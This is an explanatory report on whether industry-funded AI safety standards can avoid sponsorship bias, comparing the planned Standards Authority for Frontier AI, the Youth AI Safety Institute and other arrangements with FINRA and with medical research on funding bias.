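# Can industry-funded AI safety standards avoid sponsorship bias in their content?

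## What would sponsorship bias look like in a safety standard?

Sponsorship bias is a systematic tilt in content towards the interests of its funder, whether or not anyone intended it. Most of what researchers know about it comes from medicine, where they have compared drug trials by funder. In AI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Standards from such bodies may determine which AI systems count as safe, so the same bias could matter there.

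A safety standard is a published text that sets out what a product or company must do, or how it must be tested, to count as safe. Two of the most prominent standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define a standard more narrowly, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi adopt that definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, but they observe that guidance from industry groups and government institutes often works like a formal standard in practice. The wider definition is more useful for examining sponsorship bias, because a company-funded group can publish influential testing guidance without putting it to a vote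 at ISO.

### How a draft becomes a standard

At ISO, a proposal first goes to the national standards bodies that sit on the relevant committee. A simple majority must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group then writes the draft, and the committee comments on successive versions until it reaches consensus on the technical content. All of ISO's national members then have three months to show the draft to interested parties at home, comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. ISO also describes a final two-month vote with the same thresholds, but according to Standards Norway, an approved draft now goes straight to publication unless the committee's leadership asks for that vote.

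The wider vote comes after the working group has chosen the structure and most of the wording, so outsiders react to a nearly finished text.

The first standard written to support the EU's AI Act took a similar route, with a public authority involved at the start and the end. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, for a set of AI standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025. Their joint committee on AI drafted the standard. Commission officials attended as observers and did not write the text. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went out to national members in October 2025, and CEN and CENELEC approved the final version, EN 18286, in June 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company that provides AI systems organises its governance and documentation. The consumer organisation ANEC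 contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

Participation can also narrow when a committee falls behind schedule. In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked the same committee to let a small group of already-active experts finish six of its most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

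### How a voluntary text gains force

A standard binds nobody by itself, and law is the most direct way to give it force. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that complies with it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities have to show that the product breaks the law. A company may comply in another way, but without that protection. EN 18286 gained this status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The obligations behind it, which cover high-risk AI systems, were postponed by an amending law that the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full.

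Contracts can also make companies follow a standard. A large customer may refuse to buy from a supplier without a certificate, and the supplier then follows the standard even if the law doesn't require it. Roberts and Ziosi think this pressure is weaker in AI than in other industries, since models serve customers in many sectors and few buyers are big enough to dictate terms. A government ministry can write a standard into its procurement rules, and an insurer can make compliance a condition of cover or charge more without it. A company gains more from favourable wording when the standard is enforced in more of these ways.

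### What industry pays for, and what is supposed to contain it

A funder is a company or foundation that supports a standard with money, staff time, computing power or access. The money may be membership dues, a donation to the body's general budget, or a grant for a particular project. Some bodies also charge fees for certification, so they earn income from the companies they assess. A company can also contribute without paying the body, by seconding an engineer to a drafting group while still paying their salary, or by giving evaluators the models and computing power they need to develop a test.

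In the traditional standards bodies, staff time may matter more than cash. One interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that the strongest imbalance is between people whom big technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards and civil society experts who struggle to find five. Companies with offices in many countries can also place experts on several national committees, and each country has one vote at ISO. However, the interviewees described one large AI company, OpenAI, as largely absent from these committees. Public money offsets some of the imbalance. The EU-backed StandICT.eu programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 European experts, or roughly €8,000 each.

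The convener is the organisation that brings the parties together and runs the drafting, and it may or may not be independent of the funders. (ISO uses "convener" for the person who leads a working group.) A convener that takes industry money usually promises some combination of four safeguards.

Disclosure is a public statement of who paid and who has which ties. It is meant to expose conflicts of interest, which are financial or other ties that could influence someone's judgement, whether or not they do. Even this basic information can be missing. When the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the affiliations of the experts drafting the EU's AI standards, the Commission replied that the responsible department held no documents showing them.

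A firewall is a set of rules that keep a funder from choosing the authors, seeing drafts early, or changing or blocking the text. *Industry Sponsorship bias*, an entry in the online reference Catalog of Bias, recommends a strict version for medicine, in which companies pay into a general research fund rather than sponsor particular trials.

A balanced panel is a drafting or voting group in which no single interest may hold more than a set share of seats. Calling a panel balanced guarantees less than it suggests, because standards bodies have no agreed definition of balance and apply the idea in very different ways (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, 2021).

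Public comment is a period when anyone may object to a draft and the drafters must consider or answer the objections. ISO and the British body BSI open their drafts to the public, but some other bodies show them only to members or a selected group, according to the AI Standards Hub.

### What the term does and does not cover

Unlike fraud, sponsorship bias doesn't require deception, such as invented data. Catalog of Bias lists, among its mechanisms, a research question whose answer is true but misleading, and a trial that gives the competitor's drug at a poor dose, even though every number in the trial can be accurate.

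Sponsorship bias also differs from regulatory capture, in which officials at a public authority come to serve the industry they oversee. Sponsorship bias concerns the content of a text and can arise even when no regulator is involved. The two can occur together, for instance if an authority gives legal force to a biased standard because it has come to rely on the companies that wrote it.

Bias is hardest to distinguish from the ordinary use of expertise. Engineers at AI companies often know things about their systems that nobody else knows. If one of them points out that a proposed test gives meaningless results, the drafters should drop the test, even though this also saves the engineer's employer money. A reasonable check is whether an equally knowledgeable person with no stake in the outcome would have accepted the change for the same reasons, though such a person can be hard to find.

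Some scholars would drop the label altogether. *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* argues that *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences*

One argument is that industry funding damages research only through mechanisms that can distort any study, whoever pays for it, so calling this "industry bias" explains nothing further. This is fair for a single study. If the study used a poor dose, the dose is the flaw, and knowing who funded it adds nothing to the diagnosis. But funding may still predict which way the flaws lean across many studies, and the word "systematic" in the definition refers to that pattern.

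### Five places where content can tilt

A safety standard can favour its funders through its scope, thresholds, test methods, rules on what evidence counts, and exemptions or weak checking.

Whoever sets a standard's scope, meaning the products and companies it covers, can spare one company or burden another. The planned Standards Authority would itself set the criteria for which models need evaluation, and Meta and many open-source developers will probably fall outside the first round, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. A close parallel in medicine is the research agenda, which sponsors can influence before any study begins, as a speaker described in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

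A threshold is the number at which a product passes or fails. Under the American "four-fifths rule", selecting a protected group at less than 80% of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. Suppose an AI hiring tool selects 50% of men and 41% of women. The ratio is 82%, so the same tool would pass at a threshold of 80% and fail at 90%.

Test methods can matter just as much. A standard might require developers to check whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison. They could ask each question once, in plain English, or give a skilled team a week to get around the safeguards. The same chatbot could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

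Rules about what counts as evidence have done great harm in medicine. Catalog of Bias reports that industry representatives and researchers persuaded the US Food and Drug Administration to accept a surrogate outcome (a stand-in measurement) for a class of drugs that treat irregular heartbeat. A large trial later showed that patients taking the drugs died about two and a half times as often as those who were not. An AI standard would repeat the mistake if it accepted a high score on a multiple-choice safety quiz as proof that a product is safe in use.

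Finally, an exemption or weak checking can make a strict requirement ineffective. A standard might require thorough testing before public release but exempt models that a company uses only internally, or it might let the company certify its own results.

### Reading the numbers

Researchers usually report sponsorship bias in studies as a relative risk, which is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by its rate in another. If 50 of 100 company-funded studies favour the company's product, and 40 of 100 independent studies do, the relative risk is 50% divided by 40%, or 1.25. A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

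An odds ratio compares odds instead of shares. The odds of a favourable result are 50 to 50, or 1, in the company-funded group and 40 to 60, or about 0.67, in the independent group, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The ratio of shares from the same data is only 1.25, and the gap between the two measures can become very large when an outcome is common.

Catalog of Bias reports that reviews funded by the tobacco industry were "almost 90 times more likely" than others to conclude that second-hand smoke was not harmful. This wording is misleading because the figure is an odds ratio. By Catalog of Bias's own counts, 29 of 31 reviews (94%) by authors with industry ties failed to find harm, compared with 10 of 75 (13%) by authors without such ties. That is a relative risk of about 7, which is still a very large effect.

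A confidence interval shows how uncertain chance makes an estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the invented example of 50 against 40, the interval around 1.25 runs from roughly 0.92 to 1.70. It includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference. With ten times as many studies and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 1.13 to 1.38, and chance would be a poor explanation for the gap. Even then, something other than funding could explain it. For example, companies might mainly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising.

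### Why evidence about studies carries over only in part

Sponsorship bias is harder to identify in a safety standard than in a drug study, where a biased result misstates a measurable effect, such as the change in the death rate. Much of a standard rests instead on value judgements on which informed people differ, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the cost of reducing it. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard built on the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK because of its equality laws. A lenient threshold may therefore reflect a funder's interests, a different legal tradition, or a sincere view about costs. Standards bodies make these explanations harder to tell apart, because their procedures require participants to argue on technical grounds even when they disagree about values.

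Standards are also negotiated compromises. A company might concede a threshold to win an exemption, and the finished text may match nobody's opening position. Funders with opposed interests may partly cancel out each other's influence, but they could still agree on something that suits them all, such as less outside checking. Researchers can compare dozens of similar drug trials by funder, but they will rarely find two standards on the same subject that differ only in who paid.

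The medical evidence is most informative about test methods and rules of evidence, because these rest on claims that later experience can contradict. It is less informative about scope and thresholds, because a critic must say what a fair choice would have been before calling them biased.

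## Who pays for AI safety standards, and what independence do they promise?

AI companies now pay, or plan to pay, for several projects that define safe AI. Four things indicate how much each project's funders can influence its text: who pays, who picks the authors, who approves the result, and what happens if a funder leaves. Whether a funder can leave matters because drafters who depend on a company's money may avoid requirements the company would dislike, even if it never asks them to.

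### From a public proposal to a private plan

The most ambitious project is still a plan. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run or industry-funded body that sets rules for its members. Its members are American brokerage firms, and it works under a government supervisor.

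Hassabis wanted the new body to choose benchmarks and the scores at which a model counts as frontier. Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Most of the money would probably come from industry, since the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

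The labs would also help develop the first tests. Hassabis expected the body to build its own expertise later and write tests that the labs couldn't see in advance, which would stop them from tuning their models to the questions. Until then, the labs would pay for the tests, advise on their content and have their own models tested.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a stricter regulator, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) likens to the Federal Aviation Administration. It would be a government agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release.

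The White House considered a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for an AI body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also oversees FINRA. One reason to choose the SEC is that it has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them (Fortune, 2026). The administration also had a practical reason to want a settled procedure. According to Lawfare, it had used export controls to make Anthropic disable a new model and had put similar pressure on OpenAI, then lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

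The federal effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, Stan reports. 李 adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. If the government later gives those standards legal force, everyone else will be reacting to a finished text, much as outsiders do late in the ISO process.

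OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported plans for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the companies intend to run without government oversight.

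The proposed body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Turning promises into practices probably leaves the most discretion, because a promise to test a model "thoroughly" can become demanding or trivial depending on how that word is defined.

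In September, the working group also hadn't settled who could join or whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up. Stan notes that the companies hadn't set out any enforcement powers. As of early December 2026, they don't appear to have published a budget, a charter or voting rules, or to have announced a launch.

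The founders' influence over the leadership is clearer. The three companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser and venture capital investor, about becoming chief executive. A firewall is supposed to keep funders from choosing the standards' authors, but here the likely funders are recruiting the person who would hire those authors. 李 also names two possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Barnes founded the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. That board seat is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't mean his advice would favour OpenAI. The group hadn't yet formally contacted everyone on its list.

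### What FINRA's supervisor adds

The companies based their plan on FINRA but have left out the public oversight built into its design. To adopt a new rule, FINRA generally has to file the text with the SEC, which invites public comment and can refuse approval. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes the SEC as the system's "public backstop."

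FINRA's members can't easily leave, either. A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to belong, and expulsion can put it out of business. The membership fee therefore works much like a compulsory levy, which companies must pay by law even when they dislike the result. FINRA also has thousands of members, so losing the fees from almost any one of them would do it little harm.

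The Standards Authority would start with three companies. If they shared the cost equally and one left, the Authority would lose a third of its budget and perhaps its access to that company's models. Under Hassabis's original version, a company that refused the tests would eventually have been barred from releasing frontier models in the United States. The companies have announced no such penalty for leaving the private version.

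FINRA also differs in its board, whose public members must outnumber the industry's, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Even under this rule, public members' conflicts of interest could change over time and pull the board away from public priorities, a risk called "composition drift". Hassabis asked only that the AI body's board include independent experts, without saying how many, and the three companies haven't said whether they will keep even that requirement.

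Government supervision raises its own legal problems. The Cato Institute warns that Congress can't simply copy FINRA for AI, partly because private organisations that make and enforce public rules face constitutional objections. A voluntary body mostly avoids those objections because it exercises no public power, but it is more exposed to competition law. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a legal article on self-regulation, identifies antitrust law as the main limit on what such a body can do. Competitors that agree on release dates can look like a cartel, and Hassabis has suggested that the standards body might coordinate a slowdown among the labs. The article recommends transparent procedures and due process, which would also help outsiders notice a standard that favours its funders.

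### The dispute over industry money

The companies' main argument is that frontier testing needs people whom AI companies are competing to hire, and computing power that few public bodies can afford. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a proposal for supervised self-regulation, adds that an industry-funded body could pay market wages because government salary limits wouldn't apply to it. The proposal also argues that any regulatory scheme risks industry capture, and that a formal public process might be an improvement because technology companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying.

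This defence is reasonable for Hassabis's July proposal but much weaker for the September plan, because the improvement depends on the government and outside parties having a defined role.

Nguyen and colleagues agree that industry has to help. They see a FINRA-style body under the SEC as a potentially reasonable solution, and they acknowledge that expertise has moved into private companies. Two of them know the problem from working in government, Vinh Nguyen as chief AI officer at the National Security Agency and Elham Tabassi as chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Nguyen and colleagues disagree with Hassabis about which work the companies should pay for.

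One proposal would divide the work and finance each part separately. Only neutral, non-industry funders would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would then evaluate the models. For example, the research organisation RAND, with its national security expertise, could be paired with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights nonprofit.

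The main precedent for industry-funded AI safety standards is the credit-rating industry, where the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it. That arrangement damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. The parallel seems closer for AI auditors than for a standards body, because an AI company might look for a more generous auditor, as a bond issuer can look for a more generous agency. A single standards body has no rival to lose customers to, although it could still lose members.

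Companies currently grant outside evaluators access to models at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues also propose putting multi-year funding and access to models, including those a company uses only internally, into the same agreement. A company then couldn't quietly withdraw either one before the agreement expired.

Their proposal is weakest on the neutral money, because they don't say who would provide it. They are more definite about the convener, which they think industry cannot supply for itself. They wrote while the White House was still reviewing a government-supervised body, so their worries about independence apply even more to one that no government oversees.

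Competitors of the dominant American labs have a different complaint. In September the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused those labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere has its own interest here, but 李 reports a similar worry elsewhere in the industry, that the Authority could create a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little part in the drafting. If so, sponsorship bias could make a standard stricter, because a requirement that costs every company $10 million a year would barely affect Google but might put a small rival out of business.

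Some people doubt that the Authority would accomplish much. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry body set up by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new organisations without solving the underlying problem. The Forum's founders did put money into outside research, however. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* introduced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety studies.

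### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates films, apps and other media for parents, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026. The Institute sets child-safety standards for AI, tests products against them and publishes the results, as crash-test programs do for cars. Its annual budget is $20 million, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026).

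At the Institute's launch, Common Sense Media (2026) listed three "industry-related" funders: Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. The others were the Walton Family Foundation and several wealthy individuals, mostly from investment firms and banks. The Institute's website (Common Sense Media, *We're crash-testing AI*) now also lists the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the Bezos Family Foundation, among others.

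Industry money and philanthropy are sometimes hard to separate. Common Sense Media counts the Bezos Family Foundation as philanthropic. The foundation is a charity set up by the parents of Amazon's founder, and Amazon is a large AI company. Some individual donors come from investment firms that may own shares in AI businesses. Neither list of funders gives amounts, so an outsider can't work out how much of the $20 million comes from companies whose products the Institute tests.

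Common Sense Media acknowledges on the website that some funders make such products. It also states there that the Institute alone is responsible for the standards, tests and research, and has "complete editorial independence" over the results it publishes. Bruce Reed, who leads the Institute, told Hendrix that the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what gets published. He also pointed to Common Sense Media's history of annoying the companies it rates, including through critical assessments of its funders' chatbots.

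The most specific rule on either page is a conflict-of-interest policy that excludes current employees and affiliates of funders and partner organisations from the Institute's advisory board. The policy doesn't exclude people who used to work for AI companies, or who have ties to companies that aren't funders. One adviser, John Giannandrea, formerly led AI work at Apple and Google. Another, Mehran Sahami, holds a Stanford professorship named after the Chinese technology company Tencent. A stricter rule would exclude some people with valuable expertise, so the narrow wording may be deliberate.

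The published summary of the policy also doesn't make clear how broadly the term "affiliates" applies. A laboratory at Stanford's medical school is one of the Institute's partners, and Sahami works at Stanford's engineering school. Common Sense Media presumably doesn't treat the whole university as the partner, but the summary doesn't rule that out.

These promises address a funder's power to change or block published results and limit who can advise, but a firewall should cover more. Neither page gives a Common Sense Media rule about whether funders may see a draft standard before the public does, or about ties among the staff who write it. Early access is a practical concern because Reed said that the Institute deals directly with the companies' top people and wants them engaged from the outset. There are good reasons for this contact, since the companies will have to do most of the work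 of making their products safe, but it also gives them an opportunity to comment on a standard before anyone else can.

Independence over test results would not be enough if the companies had influenced the standard the tests use. Reed thinks agreeing on standards is harder than the technical work of testing against them, and said the public doesn't trust industry to decide what is acceptable for children.

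Reed would have been happy for a government to do this work but said the current one was "not in the mood". Company donations helped the Institute start quickly. Common Sense Media has not said what would happen to the Institute's programme if one of those companies stopped giving. The mix of donors offers some protection, but how much depends on the amount each gave, which is undisclosed.

### OpenAI's money for research on children

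OpenAI itself has made a smaller commitment in the same field. Its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, dated 12 November 2026, announces a $2 million pledge to the scientific research network of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. OpenAI made the pledge as it signed a charter on children and AI at the Paris Peace Forum.

The money will help researchers develop tools for measuring AI's risks and opportunities for children, which OpenAI hopes will inform products and policy. It isn't for a standard, but such tools could easily become the test methods in a later one. If a standard's measure counted only explicit instructions for self-harm, for example, it would miss a chatbot that gradually encourages a child to withdraw from friends.

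OpenAI says the research teams keep control of their conclusions and that the findings will be made public even if they are negative or inconclusive. The publication rule is valuable because a funder that could withhold unwelcome results would not need to alter them.

However, neither term determines which questions the researchers ask. In its announcement, OpenAI says the charter contains a research programme and safeguards for its independence, but doesn't explain who chose the programme, who selects the teams, or what happens if a donor withdraws. OpenAI also supports enforceable protections for young people that preserve their access to AI tools, and this research may inform such policies. Many people without a stake in OpenAI would agree with its position, but research that found the tools harmful to younger children could call that access into question.

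### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles began in September 2026, when King Charles invited leading figures from the AI sector to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, facilitated further confidential talks and published the result on 4 December (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). Contributors came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy.

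The Principles are much less specific than a safety standard. They contain no threshold or test method, so no company could fail a test based on them. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for "prudence at the frontier" and for a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they also call for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The Foundation says the text is not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

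Vague wording can still favour someone. The Principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress, a view that suits companies that sell it, though many people with no commercial interest in AI also hold it. The president of the Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed the text and said that engineers now had to turn it into responsible practice. Whoever does so will have to decide what prudence requires, and a funder would have more to gain from influencing those decisions than from influencing the Principles themselves.

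The Ditchley Foundation, a charity, says in *Philanthropic, corporate and institutional support* that it relies on foundations, institutions, philanthropists and companies. It describes working with leading organisations as "intellectual and financial partners" and presents these partnerships as a way to remain independent in its thinking. It also says that its trustees, who are drawn from its own governors, oversee its operation and management.

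Ditchley doesn't say in its announcement who paid for the AI discussions, or whether any participating company is also one of its financial partners. A convener from outside the industry may well have restrained the companies, but the talks were confidential, so the public can see only the finished text, not how the wording changed or who asked for the changes.

### The arrangements side by side

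The table includes FINRA for comparison. "Not stated" means that the organisers give no answer in the announcements and web pages described above.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the authors | Who approves the text | What happens if a funder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Brokerage firms, through compulsory membership | FINRA, whose board has a majority of public members | FINRA, then in most cases the SEC | The firm generally has to stop selling securities to the public |
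| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Probably the founding companies; no published budget | The founding companies are looking for its leaders | Undecided; the companies plan no government oversight | No announced penalty; the Authority could lose money and access to models |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Foundations, individuals, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest | Common Sense Media | The Institute alone | Not stated; other donors would remain |
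| Children's research network | OpenAI ($2 million); other funders not stated | Not stated | The research teams control their conclusions | Not stated |
| Dumfries House Principles | Not stated | The King convened the first participants; Ditchley facilitated the later talks | Not stated | Not stated; the text is already public |

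## Does company funding change the results of medical studies and treatment guidelines?

Studies funded by drug and device companies favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do. The main evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network of researchers who summarise medical evidence. Much less is known about whether company funding changes treatment guidelines, which resemble safety standards more closely than a single trial does because they recommend what doctors should do.

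### How often studies favour their funder

Lundh and colleagues found 75 papers that had grouped drug or device studies by funder and compared the results. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. A similar comparison, *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, covers 192 published trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. The reports of 95 trials declared industry funding, but only 20 of those reports disclosed the sponsor's role.

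Company-funded studies reported favourable results on efficacy (how well the product works) 1.27 times as often as other studies. Chance is a poor explanation for this difference (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies were favourable, about 64% of company-funded ones would be. Company-funded studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

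Lundh and colleagues describe harms results as similar in company-funded and other studies, but only four papers had the necessary data. The relative risk was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so company-funded studies might report reassuring results on side effects anywhere from about a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often. This finding gives no grounds for assuming that funders do not influence harms data.

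Conclusions also matched results less often in company-funded studies (0.83, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.98). For example, a paper might report no clear difference between two drugs but still recommend the sponsor's drug as a promising option, which would mislead a doctor who read only the last paragraph.

Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, and her co-authors rated its evidence as moderate in quality for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. Given these ratings, Bero's description of the review as "definitive evidence" of bias, reported in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), seems too strong.

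In an older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), Lexchin and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 4.05 for outcomes that favoured the sponsor. If 72% of independent studies and 91% of company-funded studies were favourable, the odds ratio would be about 4 and the relative risk about 1.27. The two reviews' results may therefore reflect much the same pattern, and the higher number in the older one doesn't show that the bias has since shrunk.

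### What ordinary quality checks miss

Reviewers of medical evidence usually judge a trial with a checklist that covers whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, whether too many patients dropped out, and whether the report left out some outcomes. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-funded and other studies on these points. Company-funded studies reported satisfactory blinding 1.25 times as often as other studies (1.05 to 1.50). Blinding means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which drug.

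Careless work therefore doesn't explain why company-funded studies come out better. A checklist like this tests how well researchers ran a trial, but much of the opportunity for bias lies elsewhere. *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* lists several examples, including the choice of comparison drug, the dose and timing, and how researchers code side effects. An auditor who checks only whether an AI company ran a safety test correctly would likewise miss any bias in the choice of test.

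But the companies' defenders can also cite the clean checklists. If company-funded trials are as rigorous as any others, perhaps their results are true, and companies get favorable results because they pay to test good drugs.

### Do companies simply back better drugs?

Company funding does change results to some extent. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies fund trials of more effective drugs and choose weaker drugs to compare them with. A simple count of favourable trials can't separate the effects of these choices from any bias in the trials themselves.

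The economist Oostrom compared trials of the same pairs of drugs under different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, and Eli Lilly sold its rival Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Oostrom applied this method to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug's advantage over the other treatments in a trial was 49% larger when its manufacturer was involved. Trials comparing the antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo illustrate the calculation. With the manufacturer involved, 47% of patients on paroxetine and 31% of those on the placebo responded to treatment, a gap of 16 percentage points. Without the manufacturer, 25% and 23% responded, a gap of two points. The 14-point difference between the gaps is the estimated effect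 of sponsorship for that comparison.

This is a good answer to the claim that companies simply fund drugs that work better, since the drug is the same in both cases. It deals less fully with confounding, the possibility that company-funded and other trials differ in some further way that affects the result. For instance, companies tend to test a drug early in its life, when an unusually lucky run of results may have helped it get approved. When Oostrom adjusted for the time since approval, the effect fell by less than a fifth. However, the study covers only psychiatric drugs, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to show a clear effect on their own.

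The effect was also larger when Oostrom compared industry-funded trials only with each other (83%) than when the comparisons included trials without industry funding (39%). This makes sense if each company tilts trials towards its own drug, because a rival's trial would then favour the other drug, while a university has no reason to favour either.

Most of the effect seems to arise after the trials are over. When a manufacturer was involved in a trial, good results for its drug made publication much more likely. The link was weaker for drugs whose manufacturers weren't involved. To estimate how many trials were missing, Oostrom looked at 163 relevant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them in the sample. If the sample includes one in four of the trials actually run, unpublished trials would account for about 90% of the sponsorship effect. Under a more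 cautious assumption, they would account for about half. Oostrom considers both estimates rough.

Recorded differences in trial design, such as dose, length and patients' age, accounted for only about 4% of the effect. The interval around that estimate runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still matter a good deal. Oostrom also had no data on some design features, such as how closely doctors monitored patients.

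A company can therefore bias the evidence without altering any trial, by leaving some trials unpublished. A guideline based on the published studies will have the same bias, even if none of the experts who wrote it has ever taken money from the company.

Requiring researchers to register trials before they start should help if missing trials are the problem, because outsiders can then see which results were never published. The sponsorship effect fell after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration. Lexchin had been much more pessimistic when discussing an earlier version of the Cochrane review with CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, and said that a decade of changes "haven't made any difference". For psychiatric drugs, Oostrom's evidence is probably more informative because it compares the same drug pairs before and after the change. But transparency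 rules and publishing habits changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

The association persists in prominent recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-sponsored trials. When industry was the only funder, 92% of the trials favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% when industry shared the cost. Those trials covered many different products, so part of the gap could come from companies fully funding trials of their most promising products.

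Company funding doesn't always bias results in favor of the company's product. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports larger benefits from statins in animal studies without industry sponsors. One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to spend millions on human trials wants an accurate answer, while an academic may mainly want a striking one. If so, the effect of company funding depends partly on the stage of research it supports.

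### Reviews of the evidence

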